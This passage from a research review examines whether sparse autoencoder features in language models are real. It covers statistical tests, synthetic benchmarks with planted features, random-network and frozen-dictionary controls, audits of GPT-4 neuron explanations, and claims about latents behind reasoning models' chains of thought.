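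One solution is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000016. This makes even one false discovery unlikely but can miss most of the real ones. A common compromise is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of discoveries that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the researcher chooses a tolerable false discovery rate α, ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/m, and counts the first k as discoveries.

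*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) applied this procedure to ablation tests in Gemma 2 2B, with one test per layer against size-matched random controls. With one type of dictionary, 24 of 25 layers passed. Layer 1 failed with a p-value of 0.047, which would have counted as significant if it had been the only test.

Enkhbayar (2025) applied a method called knockoffs to individual latents in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* Enkhbayar took the 512 latents most active on film reviews from a Pythia-70M dictionary of 32,768 and made an artificial copy of each. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but they carry no information about sentiment that the originals lack. Enkhbayar then trained a classifier to predict sentiment from the originals and copies together, and scored each latent by the size of its weight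 minus the size of its copy's weight. An irrelevant latent is equally likely to have a positive or negative score, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, the method kept 129 latents.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations does not follow. The procedure limits false positives, but a latent can still fail because its link with sentiment is weak or because other latents carry the same information. The limit on false positives also relies on treating the latents' values as normally distributed, although they are never negative and are often exactly zero.

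Researchers also need to test latents on text they did not use to select them. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), which studied dictionaries for two Pythia models, selected latents on one part of the data and tested them on another. The twelve latents that first seemed most selective had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in the held-out text, too few for an intervention test.

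Controlling false discoveries limits how many latents are selected by chance, but a test for correlation with sentiment still shows only correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that, for a broad class of models, data on activations and outputs do not in general determine the effect of an intervention, because the intervention can push the activation in a direction that ordinary text never explores. They illustrate this with the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which a method with false discovery control had selected 39 latents in Gemma 2 9B. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but the wider results agree with it. Among single-latent ablations that had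 an effect, predictions from a linear probe got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for predictions from the model's gradients.

### A sequential test based on ablations

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (ICML 2026), Khera uses interventions from the start to test whether the model needs a latent for some behaviour. Paired ablations give each latent an evidence value, or e-value, which works like a gambler's winnings.

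In a simplified version, each pair compares ablating the latent with ablating an unimportant one on the same prompt. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets half the current capital on each pair, at even odds, that ablating the latent does more damage. The capital grows by half after each win and halves after each loss, so eight wins in a row bring it to about 26. If the latent does not matter, wins and losses are equally likely, and the chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

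The word "ever" makes this better than an ordinary p-value, which is valid only if the researcher fixed the number of tests beforehand. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, points out that researchers often look at the results after 100, 500 or 1,000 interventions and then decide whether to continue. With an ordinary p-value, stopping as soon as the result looks good raises the false positive rate above the stated rate. Betting allows researchers to look after every round and stop at any time without this problem.

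To limit false discoveries among K latents, Khera uses a version of Benjamini–Hochberg for e-values, which accepts the largest group of k latents in which every e-value is at least K/(kα). With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, each latent in a group of six needs an e-value of about 297, or 15 straight wins in the simplified game. A latent accepted alone needs 1,780, or 19 straight wins. With 32,000 candidates, a latent accepted alone needs 640,000, but 33 straight wins are enough. The number of wins needed therefore grows slowly with the size of the dictionary, although every latent still needs its own ablations. The correction also remains valid when the latents depend on one another, as latents in the same dictionary usually do.

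Khera first tried the procedure on artificial data with known answers, where it made no false discoveries in ten runs and found latents with larger effects more often. Khera then applied it to GPT-2 Small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The procedure kept six of the 89 candidates, and five of the six already had published descriptions that fit the task. Knockoffs kept none on the same data. The six are therefore well supported, but the other 83 may still matter. Their effects may be too small to detect, or other latents may take over when one is missing, as in the "inning" example.

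Asiaee applies the same betting method to whole circuits. With a simple standard bound and a sample size fixed in advance, measuring a circuit's fidelity to within five percentage points at 95% confidence takes 738 interventions, and measuring it to within one point takes more than 18,000. The betting method needed 10 to 30 times fewer interventions than a comparable bound that also allows early stopping. Some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported.

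### Planted features

A statistical guarantee depends on its assumptions, so this view also requires trials with known answers. The 128-feature experiment mentioned earlier was small. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides a standard test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generate artificial activations without a language model and try to imitate the structure of real ones.

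For each sample, a program first decides which features are present, 34 on average. Each feature has a probability between 0.05% and 40%, and certain features tend to occur together. About two-thirds of all features belong to a hierarchy, in which a specific feature such as "dog" can be present only if its parent "animal" is. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", never appear together. The program then gives each present feature a strength and adds up their directions, which overlap slightly. Researchers train an autoencoder on 200 million such samples and compare its latents with the planted features in two ways.

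The match of directions pairs latents with features, using the one-to-one pairing that gives the best total, and averages the similarity of each pair:

MCC = (1/n) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|

Here wⱼ is the direction of a latent, dᵢ is the direction of the feature paired with it, both have length 1, and n is the number of pairs. A value of 1 means that, within each pair, the two directions lie along the same line.

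The match of activity treats each latent as a detector for the planted feature closest to it in direction. It combines the latent's precision P with its recall R, the share of the feature's appearances on which the latent is active:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

averaged over latents. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When features varied more in strength, every type of autoencoder matched the directions better and the activity worse, because weak appearances of a feature are hard to tell from overlap with its neighbours.

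The best autoencoder reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on the same activations with the correct labels averaged 0.974. The matching pursuit autoencoder gave the best reconstructions but did poorly on both matches. When the features overlapped more, its reconstructions improved while its matches got worse. Only a test with planted features could reveal this, because on a real model the better reconstruction would have looked like progress. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) has since used the same data to check the field's benchmarks, as a later section describes.

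The main objection to planted features is that they build in the assumptions being tested. The designers made every feature in the benchmark a direction, but real models may represent some concepts in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, and that real networks may contain structure no one has thought to imitate. They reply that the benchmark sets a minimum standard. Autoencoders rest on the assumption that features are directions, so a design that fails when this is true by construction is unlikely to work when it is only approximately true.

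This reply justifies rejecting a method that fails, but it gives little reason to trust one that passes. Even a failure is not conclusive, because the artificial data may be harder than real data in some respects. The designers guessed the strength of the hierarchy and the correlations, and their recommended dictionary has 4,096 latents for 16,384 features. They chose the small size on purpose, since they expect real models to have more features than any dictionary has latents. The benchmark does reproduce patterns that researchers have seen in language models, including the advantage of probes over latents, which supports the designers' choices.

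### Board games and a known circuit

Another way to answer the objection is to use a real trained network on a subject where the answers are known. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used small language models trained only on lists of moves from chess or Othello. The chess model plays a legal move 99.8% of the time, and linear probes can read the board position from its activations. Explanations can therefore be checked against the position, which in chess consists of 768 yes-or-no properties, one for each kind of piece on each square.

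Coverage is the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each property, averaged over the properties. For board reconstruction, the team first finds latents that indicate a property with at least 95% precision in 1,000 games. It then uses them to fill in the board in 1,000 other games and computes the F1 of the result. The table shows the best scores.

| | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
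|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents, random model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Latents, trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Together, the latents contain most of the information about the position, but few of them correspond to one piece on one square. For example, a latent that responds to a common arrangement of several pieces reliably indicates each of those pieces, but it does not respond to most positions in which that piece appears. Low coverage is therefore not always a fault of the dictionary, since the model itself might store arrangements rather than individual pieces. The answer key records the board properties that the researchers chose, but not how the model represents them.

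In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) came closer to an answer key for the model's own computation. They used the task with Mary and John because earlier researchers had worked out which parts of GPT-2 Small solve it. According to that work, the relevant facts are the name to be written, the repeated name and the order in which the names appear. For each possible value of each fact, such as "the repeated name is John", they averaged the activations over prompts with that value and subtracted the overall average. To change a fact, they removed the direction for the old value and added the one for the new value. In over 80% of cases, the model then gave the same answer as when they copied in the activations from a prompt with the new value.

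A good dictionary for this task therefore exists, but the autoencoders did not find it. Edits using autoencoders trained on the task's own prompts could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name to be written, but they required altering more latents. With autoencoders trained on general web text, edits often required altering 32 or more latents and worked about as well as edits using dictionaries of random directions. Makelov and colleagues did not tune the autoencoders thoroughly, so better ones may have been possible.

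They also found a failure that no one could have noticed without already knowing the correct features. At one point in the circuit, the name to be written and the repeated name both affect the output, but autoencoders learned latents for many of the names to be written and few of the repeated ones, whatever the training settings. The directions for the names to be written were slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, latents for the repeated names began to appear.

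### Graded evidence and auditing

Most claims about language models can't be checked against known correct answers, so some researchers propose grading the evidence for them instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues give separate criteria for each kind of claim. The criteria for labels appeared earlier, and the table summarizes the rest.

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | Correlation on training data | Success on held-out data, compared with a baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision, checks for confounding and leaked data |
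| The latent has a role in the model's mechanism | Joint activity with other latents, or effects without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Texts that differ only in meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
| The latent controls behaviour on a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other abilities checked | Matched baselines and tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

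By these criteria, the experiments on the Arabic-script latent are moderate evidence that it plays a role in the mechanism, since the interventions had the predicted effects but did not test other pathways. None of the criteria accounts for how many latents the researcher tried before finding a good one, so a study could meet most of them and still report a result that arose by chance.

The *Case Study* from Mechanistic Validity, an auditing framework, is harsher. It rates autoencoder latents as a class on 27 criteria, many borrowed from fields such as pharmacology and measurement theory, and places them between the framework's two lowest grades, "Proposed" and "Causally suggestive". It compares steering at five or ten times a latent's usual activation to an overdose, and notes that researchers rarely measure the side effects. It also cites low agreement between training runs, which a later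 section discusses. Some of its verdicts overlook existing work. For example, it calls specificity untested, although hard negatives and RAVEL's isolation score both test forms of it.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) focus more on what happens after publication. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right and that differences in method had made their results impossible to compare. Replications, failed attempts and criticisms that might reveal such problems sooner are now scattered across forums, chat servers and private messages. They propose a public platform where researchers can add this material to a paper's record at any time. The community could also use the platform to turn good practice into guidelines,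 such as running every method on a random model and reporting unfavourable examples. They want these guidelines to stay minimal and open to revision, because passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, so that if someone found a fault in a widely used dictionary, readers could look up every result that relied on it.

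## Whether the scores tell learned features from random ones

Two groups have run random controls of this kind on sparse autoencoders. One randomised the language model and trained ordinary autoencoders on its activations, to test whether a good score requires a trained model. The other kept a trained model and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, to test whether a good score requires a learned dictionary. Both found that several standard scores changed little, though the results differed a good deal from one score to another. These results support a narrower conclusion than some readers' claim that autoencoders find nothing real.

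### Transformers with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared trained Pythia models of five sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with four variants of each. For the first, they redrew every weight at random but kept the mean and variance of each weight matrix. For the second, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output. The third was the model before training. The fourth, a control, had the trained weights but received a new random vector for a token each time it appeared.

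They trained TopK autoencoders on each version, using 100 million tokens of web text. Each autoencoder had 64 latents per activation dimension, with 32 active at a time. A language model then labelled 100 randomly chosen latents from each autoencoder. The team scored the labels by fuzzing, this time as an AUC, where guessing gives 0.5.

In most settings, the average scores were about as high for the random networks as for the trained ones. Only the control fell to chance. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the individual scores of sixteen latents from the trained model range from 0.63 to 0.99, while those of control latents from the early layers range from 0.46 to 0.57. Detection scores and explained variance showed broadly the same pattern. Using ten times more training text made no difference on the two models where the team tried it.

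The team could not compare how well the models predict text when reconstructions replace their activations, because a random network predicts text badly even with its original activations.

The interpretability score also did not reflect a defect unrelated to random weights. When the team trained dictionaries for Pythia-1B with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time, these explained clearly less variance than the larger dictionaries, but their interpretability scores were about the same.

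### What the latents of a random network respond to

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues tried a random version of their one-layer model. Many of the resulting latents responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and the team could not find sensible interpretations for the others.

The examples from Heap and colleagues look similar, with each latent responding to one word regardless of its meaning. In the untrained Pythia-6.9B, one latent responds to "trainers" in passages about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. In a copy with every weight redrawn at random, another responds to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

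To measure this, the team calculated how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens:

H = − Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token v, in the passages that activate the latent most strongly. The entropy is 0 if the latent responds to only one token. It did separate the networks, rising from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models but staying low in the random networks. In the control it was high throughout, because no token had a fixed vector for a latent to respond to.

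Entropy is more informative when combined with label quality. The control shows that high entropy alone is not a good sign. In random networks, labels tended to fit worse the more tokens a latent responded to. The trained model also had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their labels. One of these, at layer 20, responds to the first part of surnames such as Dunham and Jolie. It has an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90.

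An average score hides this difference because latents that respond to single words are easy to label. A random network with many such latents can score as well as a trained network whose latents are more varied. In Pythia-6.9B, the trained model's scores fell in the later layers, where its latents were less tied to particular words. Anyone who chooses layers or dictionaries by average score may therefore be rejecting the features that only training can produce.

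### Why random networks yield readable latents

Random weights do not destroy the information in a text. Suppose an activation is x = Dz + ε, where z lists the strengths of a few present features, the columns of D are their directions and ε is a little noise. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Multiplying by W changes the directions but not the list z, so the same few features are present. An autoencoder trained on Wx can therefore find latents that match the features in the original input.

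Real layers are not purely linear, so Heap and colleagues also passed artificial data with 512 planted features through a small random network with a ReLU. An autoencoder could describe the network's outputs with few active latents, but it needed only slightly more when the input was unstructured noise. A random network may therefore preserve sparse structure in its input or create it, and the team does not determine which matters more in Pythia.

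To the extent that a random network preserves the structure of its input, a readable latent in it can track a real property of the text that the network never learned to represent. The word "trainers" is in the text, the activations carry that information, and a label that names the word describes the latent correctly. The label's high fuzzing score is therefore justified, but, as in the dead-salmon argument, it is not evidence that the model learned the concept.

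Heap and colleagues narrowed their conclusion between versions of their paper. In the first, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, they suggested that autoencoders provide limited insight into what a model has learned to compute. In the version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, they instead faulted the metrics and added that their result does not imply that autoencoders fail to learn meaningful features from trained models.

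### Dictionaries with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted the autoencoder. They worked mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, with dictionaries of 73,728 latents. They compared fully trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. Training still adjusts the encoder, which decides when each latent is active.
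- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that determine which texts excite a latent most. Training adjusts only the threshold for activity and the latent's direction.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, as long as its cosine with its random start stays at 0.8 or above. The encoder is free to learn.

The table gives results for BatchTopK, a version of TopK that lets the number of active latents vary by token. Here the average is 160 per token. Each figure is a mean over three training runs. Guessing gives 0.5 on the probing tests, and an edit with no effect gives about 0.5 on RAVEL.

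| | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

To measure interpretability, the team labelled 200 latents from each dictionary and tested each label on 50 active and 50 inactive passages. The soft-frozen version scored 0.88, and the fully trained one scored 0.90. Some latents from the soft-frozen version and the frozen encoder had labels such as "words expressing kindness" and "names of sports teams", but only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7.

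According to the paper's abstract, the baselines match trained autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72 on the RAVEL test). No single baseline achieves all three scores. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing but 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on RAVEL but 0.66 on probing.

The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on reconstruction and on RAVEL. In the JumpReLU design, freezing the decoder lowered explained variance from 0.85 to 0.58. Across several levels of sparsity, the paper reports RAVEL scores of 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen BatchTopK decoder and 0.72 to 0.74 for the fully trained version. The gap is larger than it looks, since useless edits already score about 0.5. Some of the gap may come from poor reconstruction, because the edit writes the decoded latents back into the model.

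Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 19 and on Llama 3 8B. Across all settings, the fully trained autoencoders did significantly better on RAVEL than fully frozen versions in 20 of 24 comparisons, but not significantly better than soft-frozen versions in any of six. With only three runs per version, the test could easily miss a real difference. The extra settings also provide little evidence about editing, because even the fully trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53 there, so a baseline could match them without editing well.

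Random directions came closest to learned ones in the test that probes with a single latent. With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder scored 0.702 and the fully trained version 0.704. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the small gap to the size of the dictionary, since some of its many latents will line up with a concept by chance. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative, but the best of 73,728 random directions will have a cosine of about 0.09 with any given direction. The test uses whichever latent separates the examples best, so having more latents to choose from tends to raise the score.

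With five latents, training made more difference. The team calls the gaps of 3% to 8% modest, but at layer 19, where the gap was largest, the error rate rose from 10% to 17%.

### How far a soft-frozen direction can move

The close match on both interpretability and editing depends on the soft-frozen decoder. Korznikov and colleagues describe its directions as nearly fixed and credit its success to "vanishingly small adjustments". But a cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning.

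Let r be a latent's random start and d the direction that unrestricted training would find, both of length 1. In this many dimensions they will be almost at right angles. Now consider

w = 0.8 r + 0.6 d

This vector also has length 1, because 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so it satisfies the rule, and its cosine with d is 0.6. The typical cosine between random directions is 1/√2304, or about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent's cosine with a learned direction can therefore be almost thirty times that of a typical random latent.

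The team supports its reading by calculating the chance that any of the 73,728 random starts has a cosine of at least 0.8 with a given feature. That chance is below 10⁻³¹⁵, so practically no soft-frozen latent can point exactly at the feature. The calculation is correct, but it rules out only an exact match. A latent with a cosine of 0.6 has picked up a good part of the feature's direction, and the calculation doesn't show that this part came from chance.

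Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits on how far each direction could move from its random start. If a direction must keep a cosine of at least τ with its start, its cosine with a learned direction at right angles to that start can be at most √(1 − τ²). The table lists this maximum with their results and also includes the frozen decoder, which has the same kind of random start.

| Lowest cosine allowed with the start | Highest possible cosine with the learned direction | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
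|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (fully trained) | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The team emphasises how little the probing and RAVEL scores change between 0.80 and 0.95. For RAVEL, the bottom two rows suggest a different explanation, which is that a little learning produces most of the gain. Letting each direction turn by just 18 degrees closes about 60% of the gap in explained variance between the frozen and fully trained versions, and about three-quarters of the gap on RAVEL. Probing shows no such pattern. The frozen decoder even scores slightly better on it than the soft-frozen ones, so the probing score seems almost unaffected by what the directions have learned.

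Ordinary training does not move the directions far at first either. After a tenth of its training, one JumpReLU autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. At that point, most of its directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting directions. Korznikov and colleagues see this as evidence that autoencoders rely mostly on their random starting directions. The result also means that a soft-frozen decoder is more like an autoencoder stopped early than like a random dictionary.

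Both decoder baselines also leave the encoder free to train. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and the interpretability score depends only on that. The frozen encoder is therefore the fairer random control for this score, and most of its latents scored poorly. A minority were readable, which is less surprising given that Gemma itself was fully trained. If Gemma places texts about sports teams close together in activation space, a random direction with a high threshold will sometimes pick out that cluster.

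Part of the criticism still holds. A soft-frozen dictionary scores about as well as a normal one on interpretability and editing, even though it cannot contain the exact directions of the model's features. Those scores therefore cannot show that a dictionary has found the right directions, but they also do not show that a trained dictionary is no better than a random one.

### The test with 3,200 planted features

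The same team tested autoencoders on artificial activations whose true features were known. The features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, and each activation was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. In one setting, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000, to imitate the long tail of rare features in real models. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents, one for each feature, and the average number of active latents matched the average number of active features. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the feature's.

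When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders explained 67% of the variance but recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When some features were more common than others, they explained 71% of the variance. BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU recovered 225 (7%), nearly all of them among the most common.

This is strong evidence that good reconstruction does not guarantee correct features. It is weaker evidence about autoencoders in general, because the plain TopK design recovered 99.9% of the features in one setting and 43% in the other. The data therefore had enough information for an autoencoder to find far more of the features than the other designs did. The preprint abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* said only that autoencoders recover 9% of true features, while the abstract of the version for the ICML 2026 conference says that three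 of the four designs recover 7–9%.

Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's success an artefact of the simplified data because, on real Gemma activations, frozen versions of TopK again scored close to the fully trained one. But if, as the team believes, these scores cannot detect whether an autoencoder has found true features, they also cannot show that TopK fails to find them in Gemma.

The artificial data may also be harder than real activations in one respect. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.1 in 100 dimensions, five times as large as in Gemma's 2,304, so the planted features interfere with one another more. The data are simpler in that the features occur independently. The team argues that realistic correlations would be unlikely to help.

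It also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, the larger benchmark described in the previous section, which does include correlations. The score was the cosine similarity between each planted feature and its closest latent, averaged over all planted features. TopK scored 0.64 or 0.83, depending on the number of active latents, and the other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. All of them explained at least 77% of the variance. TopK's advantage therefore extends beyond the 100-dimensional test, though both tests use artificial data.

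Korznikov and colleagues say they want better evaluation standards, "not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm". They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new autoencoder and judging the gap between them on each score separately, without a single pass mark. They also say that if a future design substantially outperformed the baselines, that would be better evidence that its features are meaningful.

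### Averages and single latents

Both experiments mostly compare averages over many latents, which are little evidence about a single latent that researchers have tested thoroughly, such as the Arabic-script latent of Bricken and colleagues. When they switched that latent on, their model produced Arabic text. A network with random weights might well have a latent that responds to Arabic letters, but switching it on could not make the network produce Arabic text.

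Random controls can still help to judge single latents, because they show how common a result is in random networks. If a label score of 0.9 is as common in random networks as in trained ones, that score is not evidence either way about whether the model learned the feature. A label that fits a latent active on many different tokens is better evidence, because such a match is rare in random networks.

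*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) applies this idea to a network that physicists use to classify sprays of particles. Standard quality measures again did not distinguish the trained network from an untrained copy, or from data in which the researchers had shuffled each coordinate of the activations independently. The researchers therefore tested whether each latent had a causal effect, agreed with known physical quantities and reappeared in other training runs, and compared the results with both controls.

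Researchers are also beginning to use frozen baselines routinely. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies numerical descriptions of the Earth's surface, includes 18 runs with a frozen decoder alongside 90 ordinary ones.

On some tasks, a random dictionary does perform much worse than a learned one. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) uses latents to match items such as terms in different languages and statements from libraries of formal proofs. With a random encoder of the same width and average sparsity, matching was worse on every task than with the plain activations. The researchers credit the learned features for the difference. But the control was not perfectly matched, because it used one threshold for all latents, and 11% of them were never active on the sample used to set it. By contrast, the frozen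 encoder in the Gemma experiments could learn its thresholds.

A measure can also separate trained from random networks without using labels. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) measures how unevenly a dictionary's directions are spread through activation space, on a scale where the theoretical minimum is 1. It compares dictionaries that EleutherAI trained in the same way on a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, and on a copy with random weights. The random copy's dictionaries stayed within 0.7% of the minimum, and the trained model's dictionaries scored higher than these at all ten layers. So far this result comes from only one pair of models. The measure also describes a dictionary as a whole, so it can't show which latents to trust.

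## Whether a description of when a feature is active says what it does

Researchers often take a good description of when a unit is active as a guide to what the unit does. The first large check of that assumption came in September 2023, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-4's explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Jing Huang, Atticus Geiger and others tested the best of those explanations against the neurons' activity and against the effects of intervening on them, and found problems in both tests.

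### GPT-4's most confident explanations

For the activity test, the team randomly drew 300 neurons from about 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8. They read each explanation as a claim that the neuron is active on everything the explanation covers and on nothing else. To find false predictions, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that the explanation covered and put each in a sentence. To find activity that the explanation missed, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them.

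The explanations had a recall of 0.50, so they missed half of the activity in the test, in addition to having the low precision described earlier. A neuron explained as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence and active in another about the Declaration of Independence. Simulation can easily miss false predictions because it uses only a few random passages, which rarely contain the words that an over-broad explanation wrongly covers.

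For the intervention test, the team needed tasks that depend on the concept and that GPT-2 XL always gets right. One example is the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron encodes the year, giving it the value it has on "The year after 2000 is" should make the model answer 2001. Because models spread concepts over many neurons, the team tested groups of neurons. They chose numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, and used tasks such as converting miles to kilometres and naming a country's capital. In each case they swapped the values of the neurons whose explanations best matched the concept. They compared the result with doing the same to random neurons and to the neurons whose measured activity best tracked the relevant words in the test sentences.

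On most tasks, the neurons chosen by explanation had about as much effect as random ones. For numbers, they had more effect than random ones but far less than the neurons chosen by measured activity. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Swapping a single neuron did not change the answer on any task tested.

In this experiment, neurons' activity on the task itself was therefore a good guide to their effects. GPT-4's explanations lost that information. Some were wrong about activity, and many were vague. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to". A label such as "numerical values" could fit both an early neuron that detects a number and a later one that helps compare two numbers. The audit doesn't show how many of the 300 individually tested neurons had the effects their explanations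 suggest, because the intervention test used groups of neurons drawn from a much wider set.

### Latents chosen for reasoning

A later dispute concerns autoencoder latents and a more ambitious kind of label. In work first posted in March 2025, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked for latents behind the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B, a model that writes out long chains of thought before it answers. They trained a dictionary of 65,536 latents on layer 19. By comparing DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought with ordinary worked solutions to the same problems, they picked ten words that mark hesitation or a change of approach, in the manner of "perhaps" and "alternatively". They then gave each latent i a score:

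ReasonScoreᵢ = Rᵢ Hᵢ^0.7 − Nᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the latent's share of the dictionary's total average activation near these ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and Nᵢ is its share everywhere else. Hᵢ is 1 if the latent is equally active near all ten words and 0 if it is active near only one, so it penalises latents that track a single word.

The team took the 200 latents with the highest scores, read the passages that activated them and the words they promoted, and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They steered the model with each one at twice its highest observed activation. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, nine of the 46 raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point and eight lowered it by up to four points. Most of the rest made little difference.

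They ran further tests on those nine and on one latent that shortened the model's answers. They reported scores for seven of the ten, and steering with six of these beat the unsteered model on all three benchmarks. The largest gain on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition was from 53.3% to 66.7%, but the test has only 30 problems, so the gains there range from one extra problem to four. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the largest gain was from 50% to 54%. Longer chains of thought cannot fully explain these gains, because the latent with the best AIME result made them slightly shorter, while another lengthened them by up to 20.5%.

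Galichin's group also asked whether the latents came from training the model to reason. They started with a dictionary for the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained it further on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. None of the 46 latents had a close match in the original dictionary. After further training on reasoning text alone, 4% had one, and after training on both, 51% or 60% had one, depending on the order. This counts against the idea that the latents only detect words, since the base model was given the same words. However, fine-tuning may also rotate an existing direction, which this method would misclassify as new.

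In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues objected in January 2026 that text with reasoning differs from other text in its wording as well as its logic, so a latent that is more active on such text might respond only to words like "wait" or "let's". They argue that sparsity favours such latents. Suppose activations on reasoning text contain a fixed cue of length 1, plus variation of about the same total length spread evenly over 100 other directions, or about 0.1 in each. If the sparsity penalty subtracts 0.2 from every latent's value and sets anything smaller to zero, the cue keeps a value of 0.8, but the variation keeps only about 1% of its squared length. This calculation assumes an ideal dictionary with one latent per direction, and Ma's group presents the theory as a reason for testing, not as proof.

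They required a reasoning feature to be more active on reasoning than on other text, to stay inactive when other text merely contains typical reasoning phrases, and to remain active when someone rewords the reasoning. They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. From each, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from general web text. Two of the combinations used Galichin's dictionary.

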